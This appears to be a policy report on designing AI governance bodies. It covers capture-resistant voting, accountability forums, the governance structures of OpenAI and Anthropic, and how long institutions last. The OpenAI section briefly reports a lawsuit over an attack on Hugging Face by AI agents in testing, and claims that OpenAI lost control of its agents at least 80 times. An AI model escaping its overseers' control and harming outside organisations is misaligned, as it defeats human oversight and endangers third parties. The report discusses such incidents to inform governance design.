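Centralisation may also deter forum shopping. When developing countries raised intellectual property at the UN's trade and development conference, rich countries moved the subject to a specialised agency and then to the WTO, over developing countries' protests. The United States has led most of the successful moves of this kind. Weaker parties sometimes benefit from forum shopping, as when campaigners left a stalled UN forum and obtained a ban on landmines elsewhere. For frontier AI, the danger of forum shopping is greater than the opportunity, because the states and companies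 most able to choose a forum are the ones the rules need to bind.

Cihon and colleagues argue that centralisation could make capture either easier or harder. A single central institution lowers lobbyists' costs by giving them one target. But many parallel institutions favour rich companies over small charities, because only the companies can send people to every meeting. Cihon and colleagues do not decide which arrangement is more prone to capture, and conclude that a body's design matters more than how centralised it is.

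The WTO's experience supports their caution, because political weight did not protect that central body from a single member's veto. In December 2019 its appeals court stopped hearing new cases because the United States had blocked the appointment of judges, which any member could do.

Together, these arguments favour centralising a few powers and spreading the rest. Minimum safety rules and the power to stop a dangerous training run or release should apply everywhere, or developers will move to wherever regulation is weakest. Many institutions can handle testing, research and decisions about local use. Because the central powers would be the most valuable to capture, the voting system that controls them needs the most careful design.

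### Nine boards and one funder

Suppose nine boards decide by majority whether a developer may release a model, and the developer has a 20% chance of capturing each one. Suppose also that captured boards always vote the way the developer wants. It controls the decision if it captures five or more, and if the captures are independent the chance of that is

P = Σ C(9, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(9 − k), summed from k = 5 to k = 9

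which comes to about 2%. With a single board, the chance would be 20%, so the nine boards have cut the risk by a factor of ten.

Now suppose that one funder pays all nine boards, and that the developer has a 20% chance of capturing this funder, who can then direct every board. The risk goes back to 20%, so the nine boards offer no more protection than one, even though they still meet and publish minutes separately.

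Most real cases fall in between. If nine otherwise independent boards rent computers from one supplier, and there is a 5% chance that the developer gains control of all of them through that supplier, the total risk is about 7%. Adding ten more boards would reduce it only to about 5%, because the new boards would use the same supplier. Removing the shared supplier instead would reduce it to 2%. A designer with a limited budget should therefore spend it on making the boards independent before adding more.

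Requiring more votes makes it harder for captured boards to force a decision through, but easier for them to block one. The table assumes nine independent boards, each with a 20% chance of capture.

| Votes needed to act | Chance that captured boards can force a decision | Chance that captured boards can block a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 2% | 2% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.3% | 9% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.03% | 26% |
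| 9 of 9 | Below 0.001% | 87% |

If every board must agree, the developer needs only one of them to block a decision, and the chance that it has at least one is 1 − 0.8^9, or about 87%.

The right number of votes depends on which mistake would do more harm. For an emergency pause, failing to act is worse, so three of the nine votes could be enough. Blocking a necessary pause would then take at least seven captured boards, which has a 0.03% chance of happening. Imposing a needless pause would take only three, which has a 26% chance, but that mistake is easier to undo if every pause ends after 90 days unless a majority renews it. Nobody can undo the release of a model once its weights are public, so permission to release one should need at least six votes.

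### Three failures

#### An African registry that one member paralysed

Five regional registries give out the numerical addresses that internet networks use. AFRINIC, a nonprofit company in Mauritius, serves Africa. CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa's Internet Registry* reports that from 2013 AFRINIC issued 6,291,456 addresses to Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles company owned by the entrepreneur Lu Heng. The Internet Governance Project, which analyses internet policy, reported in 2021 that the company was paying AFRINIC about $10,000 a year and leasing the addresses out for $2 to $3 each. At those prices, the addresses could bring in more than $12 million a year. Most of the customers appeared to be in China, and in March 2021 AFRINIC threatened to take the addresses back because the company was using them outside Africa.

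Cloud Innovation responded with lawsuits. In July 2021 the Supreme Court of Mauritius provisionally froze up to $50 million of AFRINIC's money in support of a claim for $1.8 billion, before it had heard detailed evidence. The freeze ended in October, but the lawsuits went on. AFRINIC's *Court Cases* lists 59 proceedings between June 2020 and October 2023, and Cloud Innovation started more than half of them.

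AFRINIC's troubles affected its bank accounts first and then its board. ISPA's *AFRINIC crisis meeting presentation* (2025) recounts that AFRINIC could not hold elections to fill empty board seats, and that a court ruled the remaining directors were too few to make decisions, even to appoint a chief executive. A receiver took over in September 2023 and was supposed to hold an election within six months. The election did not take place until June 2025, and the receiver annulled it after complaints of fraud, according to ISPA's *July 2025 AFRINIC crisis meeting* (2025). Members elected a new board in September 2025.

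AFRINIC was partly to blame. The Internet Governance Project called its threat an overreaction to earlier scandals and said it relied on a debatable reading of AFRINIC's own rules, although the Project also called the company's response "legal terrorism". A governing body will sometimes be wrong, and it still has to be able to work while a court decides. AFRINIC had four sister registries and members across a continent, but it was itself a single company under one country's courts, and no other registry had clear authority to take over its work.

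The repair of AFRINIC is unfinished. *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register* (Nkosi, 2026) reports that the receiver was still in office in November 2026. In February 2027 the court is expected to consider Cloud Innovation's petition to dissolve AFRINIC. Meanwhile, the registries have drafted new rules for themselves. The NRO's *Recommended Draft RIR Governance Document, Rationale Report, and Next Steps* provides for an audit every five years and a temporary operator that could run a failing registry's services for up to 90 days. ICANN and two-thirds of the registries could together start a takeover, so no single registry could veto it.

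Powers meant to rescue an institution can also become targets for capture. An earlier draft of the RIR Governance Document let 25% of a registry's members, or 2,000 members if that was fewer, propose withdrawing the registry's recognition. According to NRO's *RIR Governance Document Version 2 Status Report Q2 2026* (2026), some commenters asked for a safeguard against members from a single country or an affiliated group making such a proposal on their own.

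#### Votes for sale on the blockchain

Some blockchain projects let anyone buy voting tokens, and software carries out whatever the voters approve. One of them, Beanstalk, had an emergency procedure that allowed two-thirds of the votes to change its software after 24 hours. On 17 April 2022 an attacker borrowed about $1 billion through a flash loan, which the borrower repays within the same transaction. According to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025), the attacker used the money to hold roughly 80% of the votes for long enough to approve their own proposal and take $182 million.

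A warning sign the day before was that the proposal pointed to code the attacker had not yet published, so nobody could inspect it. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023) notes that the proposal looked like a donation to Ukraine. The attack worked because new tokens carried votes immediately. Counting only tokens held before a proposal appeared would have prevented the attacker from using the loan to win the vote. When Beanstalk restarted in August 2022, it relied on a small group of keyholders to carry out approved changes, which was safer but less decentralised.

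The attack on Compound, a lending service, was slower and broke none of its voting rules. In July 2024 a group around a large token holder known as Humpy won a vote, by about 52% to 48%, to move some $24 million of the project's tokens into the group's own investment scheme. Earlier versions of the proposal had failed, so other members were forewarned, but too few turned out to defeat it. Humpy dropped the plan within days as part of a compromise, and Compound later gave a guardian the power to veto proposals.

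Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined 48 such organisations and concluded that a veto of this kind improves security but severely undermines the promise of decentralised government. Eight had no delay between a proposal and the start of voting. According to *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks, for a takeover to be profitable the project's treasury must be worth a lot compared with the votes that control it. By that reasoning, an AI governing body should never let anyone buy votes, directly or through contributions to its budget, because a single decision could be worth billions to a developer.

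#### Nine years on Croatian Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editions in different languages largely govern themselves, through volunteer administrators who can delete pages and block other editors. From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition and gave it a far-right slant. They reversed the edits of people who disagreed with them and blocked those who persisted, which required no money. The blocks also removed people who might have voted the administrators out.

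Outsiders could see the problem with Croatian Wikipedia as early as 2013, when Croatia's education minister advised pupils not to rely on it. Fixing the problem took about seven more years, and most of the help came from outside the Croatian edition. Editors from across Wikimedia's projects banned a leading administrator, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, commissioned an outside expert to investigate.

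The Serbian edition also started in February 2003 and faced similar pressures, but it largely escaped capture. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) compares the two and suggests that three things together made the Croatian edition vulnerable: it was a valuable target, its early administrators were slow to admit newcomers as administrators, and it relied more on personal ties than on formal rules. Having hundreds of separate editions confined the damage to one language, but it also gave everyone else a reason not to intervene. For AI, a local regulator's failure could harm people far away long before seven years had passed. The wider body should therefore be required to open a review whenever a local regulator expels a set share of its critics or misses an election, and should be able to suspend that regulator's powers during the review.

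## Answering to outsiders: external accountability

For years, outsiders could see that administrators were slanting Croatian Wikipedia, but the administrators did not have to explain themselves to any of them.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, court, auditor or journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The accountability test has the same three parts: information, debate and consequences.

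### What happens when one part is missing

American courts often lack information about the sentencing software they use. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, but trade secrecy kept the court from checking how the program worked. As Rost recounts, the court ordered written warnings and barred judges from letting the score decide a sentence. It set these limits without being able to tell whether the scores deserved any weight.

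Without debate, a regulator could publish every test result and never have to explain why it approved a model that failed one. Bovens argues that transparency is not enough, because publishing something does not oblige any particular forum to examine it.

If a forum's findings have no consequences, a regulator found to have ignored a warning can carry on as before. Bovens holds that the possibility of a sanction, even one never used, distinguishes accountability from volunteering information. The forum does not have to impose the sanction itself. Many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone but often win redress, and parliament can put pressure on the minister in charge.

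A body that lacks any of the three parts is therefore not accountable, and "partial" is the best grade it can get.

Accountability also comes after a decision. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane 2005) contrasts the American president's veto, which stops a law in advance, with impeachment, which judges what an official has already done. Nine boards voting on a release are a check in advance, like the veto. They make a bad decision less likely, but if they make one anyway, nobody has to answer for it unless the designer has also provided a forum to judge it.

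### Who is entitled to judge

Grant and Keohane describe two models of who has the right to hold a powerful body to account. In the delegation model it is whoever gave the body its power, and in the participation model it is whoever the body's decisions affect. In a democracy the two groups are largely the same, because voters both choose the government and live under its laws. Internationally they can be very different. The World Bank answers to the governments that created and fund it, but it also says it wants to empower the poor, who have no vote on its board.

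Delegation makes it clear who has authority over an institution, but most of that authority belongs to the most powerful governments. Grant and Keohane note that senior World Bank officials who badly antagonised the US government, such as the chief economist Joseph Stiglitz, had to resign. Grant and Keohane consider this proper under the delegation model. In an AI governing body it would be a warning sign, because if one government can remove an official who displeases it, the body is accountable to that government and probably fails the decentralisation test.

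Participation has the opposite difficulty, because it is hard to say who counts as affected. Grant and Keohane point out that if being affected were enough, everyone who buys petrol could take part in the meetings of OPEC, the oil producers' cartel. They also doubt that there is a global public able to judge institutions. In surveys across 70 countries in the 1990s, only 15% of people identified mainly with their continent or the world. Frontier AI could affect nearly everyone, so participation would entitle about eight billion people to judge the institution, and its designer would have no way to convene them.

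Grant and Keohane therefore identify seven accountability mechanisms that already work without a world democracy. The last column of the table shows how each would apply to an AI governing body.

| Mechanism | Who judges | What the penalty is | Weakness for an AI governing body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors inside the organisation | A damaged career | It is internal |
| Supervisory | Member states | Narrower powers, loss of office | The strongest states have the most say |
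| Fiscal | Funders | A smaller budget | It is also a route to capture |
| Legal | Courts | Anything from lost authority to prison | Courts ask whether the body obeyed the law, which it can do while judging badly |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Lost or costlier capital | A public regulator has no investors or customers |
| Peer | Similar organisations | Less cooperation | Peers may prefer not to criticise one another |
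| Public reputation | Peers and the wider public | Lost prestige | The public cannot judge secret test results |

They conclude that international organisations are more accountable than charities, companies or networks of officials, because states supervise and fund them. Networks do badly because it is often unclear who gave them their powers, the public is rarely involved, and cooperation among members can turn into collusion against everyone else. Komaitis's proposed network of national safety institutes would therefore need a written mandate, and each institute would need a named forum to answer to.

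### Choices for a designer

A designer has to choose the forum, its access to documents and models, the sanctions, and who may start a complaint.

The body will probably need to answer to more than one forum. A tribunal can decide whether it followed its own rules, and an assembly of member states can assess whether it used its judgement well. Bovens warns of a "problem of many eyes", in which several forums judge the same conduct by different standards, so each forum should judge a different question. The tribunal's judges should come from several countries, since AFRINIC's dependence on one country's courts helped to paralyse it.

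The body should publish its decisions, votes and reasons, but it cannot publish everything. A report on how a model helped design a pathogen, for example, might help somebody make one. The tribunal therefore needs its own technical staff, with supervised access to the models and a right to see unpublished records. It also needs a remedy for delay, such as presuming that any records not delivered within 30 days would have supported the complaint.

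Sanctions should target bad decisions and the people responsible for them rather than the body's budget. A fine would take money from testing, and a budget cut would give funders influence that the body needs to resist. The tribunal should be able to overturn a decision and send it back. Finding the person responsible is harder, because a decision passes through many committees and some of those involved will have left before anything goes wrong. Bovens considers it fairest to judge officials by what each contributed, which is possible only if the body records who recommended what. Removing a director should require the votes of several appointing authorities, so that no government can do it alone.

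Who has the right to complain deserves more attention than it usually gets. Developers will nearly always have this right, because the body's orders bind them, and they can afford lawyers. Suppose that the body wrongly blocks ten safe models and wrongly approves ten dangerous ones, and that the tribunal corrects half of the mistakes that reach it. If only developers can complain, the tribunal will correct five of the wrongful blocks and none of the wrongful approvals. Officials would also learn that they get into trouble only for being too strict.

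The right to challenge an approval should therefore extend to any member state, to accredited researchers who have found a safety problem, and to a public advocate with a separate budget. Anyone else could petition the advocate, who would have to reply in writing. The tribunal could dismiss weak cases within two weeks to prevent a flood of lawsuits like the one AFRINIC faced. A challenge to the release of open weights would have to be filed before the weights are published.

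### Citizens' assemblies and an independent layer

Hélène Landemore and John Tasioulas argue in *We need to democratize AI* that citizens' assemblies should hold AI companies to account, because neither appointed directors nor slow bureaucracies can speak for humanity. The members of such assemblies are usually ordinary people chosen by lot, who are given time to hear from experts and then reach a decision together. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a Harvard Law Review chapter, similarly argues for giving lay people a share of the decision-making authority and a say in the agenda. Choosing members by lot also offers some protection against capture, since a company cannot court them before they are selected.

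The main objection to a global assembly is that it has no obvious public to represent. Filling 150 seats by a worldwide lottery would give India about 27, China about 26 and the United States about six. That would reflect the people AI affects, but the American government would hardly feel bound by the assembly. National assemblies avoid this problem but leave out foreigners, whom a release may harm just as much.

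An assembly that only advises on future policy is also a form of participation, which Bovens distinguishes from accountability. It would do more for accountability if it reviewed the past year's decisions, questioned the director in public and could force the boards to vote again on any decision it rejected. Its authority would be modest, but the boards would have to explain their decisions to people who are independent of them.

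Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026) argues for an independent layer of oversight boards, watchdogs, academic laboratories and user councils that would answer only to the public interest. Its author is a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts on its platforms. The board's rulings on individual cases bind Meta. For example, the board overturned Meta's removal of a video in which Taiwanese authorities warned about scams, and Meta complied.

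The essay acknowledges the board's weaknesses. Meta chose many of the first members, is still the only contributor to the trust that funds the board, and is free to ignore its broader recommendations. The board has recruited its later members itself, and the essay proposes an industry-wide fund to end the reliance on one company. But a board that can stop a training run has much more power than one that can restore a video, and Meta's willingness to obey its board is weak evidence that a developer would accept the more powerful kind.

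A body that answers only to "the public interest" may answer to nobody in particular. Grant and Keohane make this point about campaign groups, few of which have clear procedures for answering to anyone except their members and donors. In 1995 Greenpeace claimed that an oil installation Shell planned to sink held 5,000 tons of oil. It later had to admit that this was a great overestimate, but its campaign had already badly damaged Shell's reputation. Independent watchdogs are useful for finding facts and starting complaints, but a designer has to settle who oversees them before they get power to impose penalties.

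### OpenAI's nonprofit control

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to limit investors' influence through their corporate structures. OpenAI started as a nonprofit, added a business that capped investors' profits, and in 2025 turned that business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares these structures with Anthropic's and Google's and concludes that all three companies ultimately resolve conflicts in favour of financial interests.

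OpenAI's experience in November 2023 supports that conclusion. Its directors had no duty to increase profits, and they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying they had lost confidence in him. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* describes how Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff who held valuable shares then put pressure on the board. Altman returned five days later, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned.

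Landemore and Tasioulas blame the directors' lack of legitimacy. Four people had made a momentous decision and explained it only vaguely, so employees and the public had little reason to defend it. That is probably part of the explanation, but better reasons might not have outweighed the money at stake for the staff. The consequences the directors faced came from people with a financial interest in the company. The public, which the nonprofit existed to benefit, had no forum in which to question either side.

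OpenAI's 2025 restructuring did come under outside review, because American states supervise charities' assets. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated for a year and a half. According to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), his office won concessions meant to ensure that charitable assets serve their intended purpose, give priority to safety and keep the company in California. Delaware's attorney general also reached a deal with OpenAI. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) explains that a special Class N share would let the foundation control the company's board even if it sold its 26% stake.

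This protects the Foundation from being outvoted by investors, but it does little if the Foundation and the company have the same directors. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the deal's first year, counts 11 Foundation directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. One of the other two is the safety researcher Paul Christiano, whom the Foundation appointed in September 2026, about six weeks before its deadline for adding an independent director. To overrule the company, those two would need four of the nine to vote against a decision they might have approved as company directors.

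The *Report Card* also says that court documents revealed business dealings between OpenAI and companies in which its leaders held shares. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract, for example, with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo had personal stakes. These dealings do not prove that anyone acted improperly, but a board with more outsiders would be better placed to ask whether anyone did.

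The hardest test began on 16 November 2026, when Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company over the July attack on Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to make changes and give up profits from the practices in question, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

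Even a state with legal powers has had difficulty getting the facts. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in September. According to the complaint, quoted in The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI replied with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. The office also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. OpenAI says that it published a technical report and an independent one, notified the organisations affected, and has engaged constructively with the office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

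OpenAI's arrangement therefore provides partial external accountability. An outside official can demand reasons and ask a court for a penalty, but it is still disputed whether that official can get the full facts. The official also answers to California's voters, although the company's models can do harm anywhere. The arrangement should be changed so that most of the Foundation's directors have no seat on the company's board and OpenAI has to hand over incident records by a fixed deadline.

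### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic was a public benefit corporation from early on, and in 2023 it added a trust to choose some of its directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that a special class of shares, Class T, let the trustees elect a growing number of directors. The five trustees have backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the arrangement is designed to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company.

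Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors, while a single share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. Public investors therefore cannot outvote the trust or the co-founders.

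The trust's majority is weaker than it looks, because the trust can count on choosing only three of the seven directors. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, it elects three directors outright. It also nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that Anthropic is using an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put its president, the co-founder Daniela Amodei, on that committee. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust also has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive.

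Anthropic says existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. This excludes investors from the choice, but also everyone else, including governments, courts and public bodies. A group that picks its own successors can drift from its purpose without anyone outside being able to replace it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus, concludes that the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust, which is supposed to restrain the founders. Employees have a separate class of shares that vote only on special matters. Mowshowitz expects the trust to take control once enough founders have left, and considers it a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

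That matters because restraint would be expensive. The Tech Portal reported that Anthropic had promised about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Trustees without shares would lose nothing in a long pause, but the directors they elect would have to pay those bills. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told reporters that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

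In February 2026, according to Just Security, Anthropic largely removed its pledge not to train or deploy models until adequate safeguards were in place. Its chief scientist said that commitments by one company no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". That is a serious argument, since one careful developer cannot make the others careful. But Anthropic could drop the pledge without anyone else's consent because it had made the promise only to itself.

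Outsiders have some power over the company. Securities law now requires it to disclose more, and the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, demanded documents about safety incidents from both Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. Delaware law lets shareholders with a large enough stake sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for neglecting their duty to balance interests, but it gives no such right to other people the company affects. None of these powers comes from the trust, and none lets an outsider remove the trustees or question their choices.

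The trust is at best partly accountable to outsiders, who can learn some facts about it but do little with them. It would need to publish its reasons whenever it elected or removed a director, and answer an outside forum's questions about those reasons. Outside authorities should appoint at least some of the trustees and be able to remove any of them for neglecting the trust's purpose. The founders and employees should be able to overrule the trust only with the consent of someone who has no stake in the company.

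## Lasting for generations

Anthropic's trust dates only from 2023, and the founders it is supposed to outlast still run the company. The durability test has a 50-year threshold and concerns what happens after founders leave.

### Why plan so far ahead

An institution that governs advanced AI should plan 50 years ahead, even though the technology changes every few months, partly because the dangers will persist. Copies of published weights can survive for as long as anyone keeps them, and people will not forget how to build such models. Also, if a country gives up building frontier AI in return for access to other countries' models, the institution must still enforce that bargain in 30 years' time, when the ministers who signed it have retired. A country that expects the institution to collapse within a decade has a good reason to continue its own programme in secret.

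An old institution may become useless long before it closes. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) argues that a rigid constitution can work well if technology and society change slowly, but may perform poorly if they change fast. Germany's 1871 constitution devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and telegraphs. A charter that defined frontier AI by the computing power used in training could look just as dated within five years.

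Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different parts of the institution. The institution itself, its duty to control dangerous models, and its promises to countries that hold back should last for generations, but its technical rules may need to change several times a year.

### How long institutions last

International organisations are the closest comparison. Governments founded 561 of them between 1815 and 2005, counting only those with at least three member states, a permanent secretariat or headquarters, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of these (39%) had ceased to exist. Those 218 had lasted 23 years on average, but this figure understates how long organisations last because it excludes those that still exist.

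Some of these deaths did little harm. Successors replaced 61 of the organisations, as the United Nations replaced the League of Nations, and another 40 merged with or joined another body. *The Death of Major International Organizations* reports that major organisations dissolve far less often than minor ones, though 21 major ones have died since 1815.

An organisation can also survive without doing its job. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) classified international economic organisations from 1950 onwards. An organisation counted as alive if it met at least once a year and made some progress towards its goals, and as a "zombie" if it kept its offices open and held some meetings but achieved little. About 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead, so roughly four in ten of the survivors were zombies. The Arab Maghreb Union, for example, met in full in 2012 for the first time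 in 18 years. A zombie fails the durability test however old it is, because it no longer serves its purpose.

Constitutions are a useful comparison because they are also meant to bind people who did not write them. Elkins and colleagues studied 792 constitutional systems in independent states from 1789 to 2006. They counted a constitution as having ended if a country suspended it, or replaced it without following the constitution's own amendment procedure. Half had ended by year 18, and only 19% lasted 50 years. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, gives a median lifespan of 19 years. *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014) adds that only 14 of more than 900 constitutions have lasted 100 years, but many of the others are too recent to have done so.

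The most encouraging figures come from Denmark, where some founders give their companies to a foundation with a duty to preserve them. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 such companies with other Danish firms and estimated that 30% of the foundation-owned companies survive beyond 40 years, against 10% of the others.

Much of that gap may come from how companies enter the sample. Founders typically set up a foundation some 30 years after starting the business, so companies that failed early never had the chance to become foundation-owned. A fairer comparison starts at age 30. Among companies that reached that age, 30% of the foundation-owned ones were gone by 60, compared with 80% of the others. The difference is still large, but founders who choose a foundation may already have been running unusually cautious companies. When Thomsen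 and colleagues compared foundation-owned companies with family firms, they found no statistically significant difference in how often they closed or were sold. Nine industrial foundations helped fund the research, which the researchers disclosed in a 2019 correction.

### What the odds imply

Suppose that a body faces the same risk of ending, h, every year. Its chance of surviving for t years is

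S(t) = (1 − h)^t

If half of all bodies survive for 19 years, h is about 3.6%. The chance of surviving for 75 years, or about three generations, is then 0.5^(75/19), which is about 6.5%. For a 90% chance of surviving that long, the yearly risk would have to be

h = 1 − 0.9^(1/75)

or about 0.14%. That is some 25 times lower than the risk for a typical constitution, and it implies a median life of nearly 500 years.

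| Yearly risk of ending | Chance of surviving 50 years | Chance of surviving 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6% (median life of 19 years) | 16% | 6.5% |
| 2% | 36% | 22% |
| 1% | 61% | 47% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 69% |
| 0.14% | 93% | 90% |

None of the groups above did as well as the last row. The Danish foundation-owned companies had a risk of about 1.2% a year between the ages of 30 and 60. Of 24 international organisations founded before 1900, 11 were still operating in 2015, which implies a risk of 0.4% to 0.7% a year. Anyone who promises that a new body will last for generations is therefore promising more than even the most durable of these groups achieved, and should be able to explain what makes the new body different.

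The formula is a simplification because the real risk changes with age. In I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), one of the constitution researchers reports that the risk of death peaks at about 27 in 1,000 at age 15 and falls to about 20 in 1,000 by age 50. Only the shape of that curve is useful here, because if the risk never exceeded 2.7% a year, at least 59% of constitutions would still be in force at age 19, which does not fit the other estimates. International organisations also become safer with age. Their survival curve falls fastest in the first 30 years and levels off at around 50 years. A new AI body would therefore be most likely to fail while it was still learning its job.

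But old institutions may be safer only because the fragile ones have already failed. Suppose 50 fragile institutions each have a 10% risk of failing every year, and 50 sturdy ones each have a 1% risk. The average risk is 5.5% at the start. After 30 years, about two fragile institutions and 37 sturdy ones remain, and the average risk has dropped to 1.5%, although no individual institution has become safer. Surviving its first few decades would therefore not necessarily make a badly designed institution secure.

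The formula also treats each year as separate, but wars and depressions kill many institutions at once. In the 1940s, 29% of international organisations died, compared with 5% in the 1980s. *What Kills International Organizations?* identifies outside shocks as a leading cause of death. An AI governance body would be most needed, and most likely to collapse, during a confrontation between the United States and China.

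### What seems to help

#### Broad membership and technical work

Over the two centuries, regional organisations in Europe were about seven times as likely to die as global ones. Organisations with more members also lasted longer, perhaps because members outside a region in crisis still needed them. However, part of the link may exist because successful organisations attract members. According to *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, losing one member may not affect an organisation's lifespan, but losing several raises its risk of death.

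Technical organisations also tended to last. The International Telecommunication Union dates from 1865 and the Universal Postal Union from 1874, and both survived two world wars. Security organisations tended to disappear most often, usually without a successor. An AI governing body would do both kinds of work, which is a reason to put testing methods, incident records and measurement standards in a separate technical institute. If governments fell out over who may build which AI systems, the institute could keep working and a later body could use its records.

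Gray argues that organisations stay alive, rather than becoming zombies, when they can attract talented people and let them make policy without constant interference from member states. The location of the headquarters affects recruitment, so governments should not use it to compensate a country for losing out elsewhere in negotiations.

#### An income of its own

Only three European regional organisations were still functioning a decade after the First World War, and two of them managed shipping on the Danube and the Rhine. The Danube commission, founded in 1856, collected dues from ships, could borrow money and issued binding rules without each member state's approval. After the war the victors removed several members, including Germany and Russia, but kept the commission because they needed its services, and it lasted until 1939.

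An endowment can give similar protection. If investments earn 3% a year above inflation, a body needs about $17 billion to spend $500 million a year indefinitely. That would free it from its funders but also let it ignore everyone else. A smaller endowment of about $3.3 billion would yield $100 million a year, perhaps enough to maintain the records, the tribunal and a core of inspectors if the levy on developers failed. The body would still need the levy for most of its work, so it would have to keep justifying the levy.

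#### Rules for succession

Elkins and colleagues see ambitious leaders as the main danger to constitutions. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937 and replaced it. The opposite problem is having nobody in charge, as when AFRINIC could not elect a board and its remaining directors were too few to act.

A charter should give directors fixed terms that they cannot extend themselves. If an election or appointment is late, a reserve chosen in advance by a different authority should take the seat automatically. Letting directors stay until somebody replaces them, which is the usual alternative, rewards any director who can delay the election. Danish foundations solve a narrower problem. When a foundation owns a company, no heir can inherit and sell it, but somebody still has to choose good people for the foundation's board.

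#### Ostrom's design principles

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom compared shared resources that had lasted under their users' control with others that had failed. The youngest of the long-lived cases was over 100 years old and the oldest over 1,000. She found eight principles that the long-lived cases tended to share. The table applies these principles to AI.

| Ostrom's principle | What it could mean for an AI governing body |
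|---|---|
| Clear limits on the resource and on who may use it | A precise list of the models and developers it covers, which staff update often |
| Rules that suit local conditions and share costs fairly | Levies and duties that rise with the risk a developer creates |
| Most people bound by the rules can help to change them | Developers and affected countries can propose amendments |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Inspectors who answer to the public and member states |
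| Penalties that start small and rise with repeated or serious offences | Warnings for late reports, and immediate stop orders for dangerous work |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | A tribunal that hears urgent cases within days |
| Governments accept the users' right to organise | The United States and China recognise the body's authority |
| Several layers of organisation for larger systems | Local bodies decide on uses, and a central one decides on dangerous releases |

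Ostrom did not claim that an institution must follow all eight principles to last, and her cases were small. Each was in a single country and affected between 50 and 15,000 people, who would often have known one another. Two of the principles need particular care with AI. Developers, unlike fishers, can pass most of the harm from a bad rule to strangers, so they should be able to propose changes but not vote on them. Light penalties for a first offence make sense for a farmer who takes too much water one night, but less sense for a developer whose first offence could be releasing a model that nobody can recall.

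#### Ways to amend

The strongest evidence on design concerns how easily a constitution can be amended, which Elkins and colleagues estimated from each constitution's formal amendment procedure. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder. They attribute this to leaders having less reason to discard a constitution they can change legally. The figures do not prove this, since countries that were already stable may have been more willing to adopt flexible rules.

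Norway's constitution has lasted since 1814, and Norwegians have made 316 amendments to it in 67 different years, gradually extending the vote and turning a constitutional monarchy into a parliamentary democracy. An amendment must be proposed in one parliament and win a two-thirds vote in a later one, after a general election, and it may not contradict the constitution's principles. The United States Constitution has lasted even longer despite being hard to amend, but courts have done much of the updating by reinterpreting the text.

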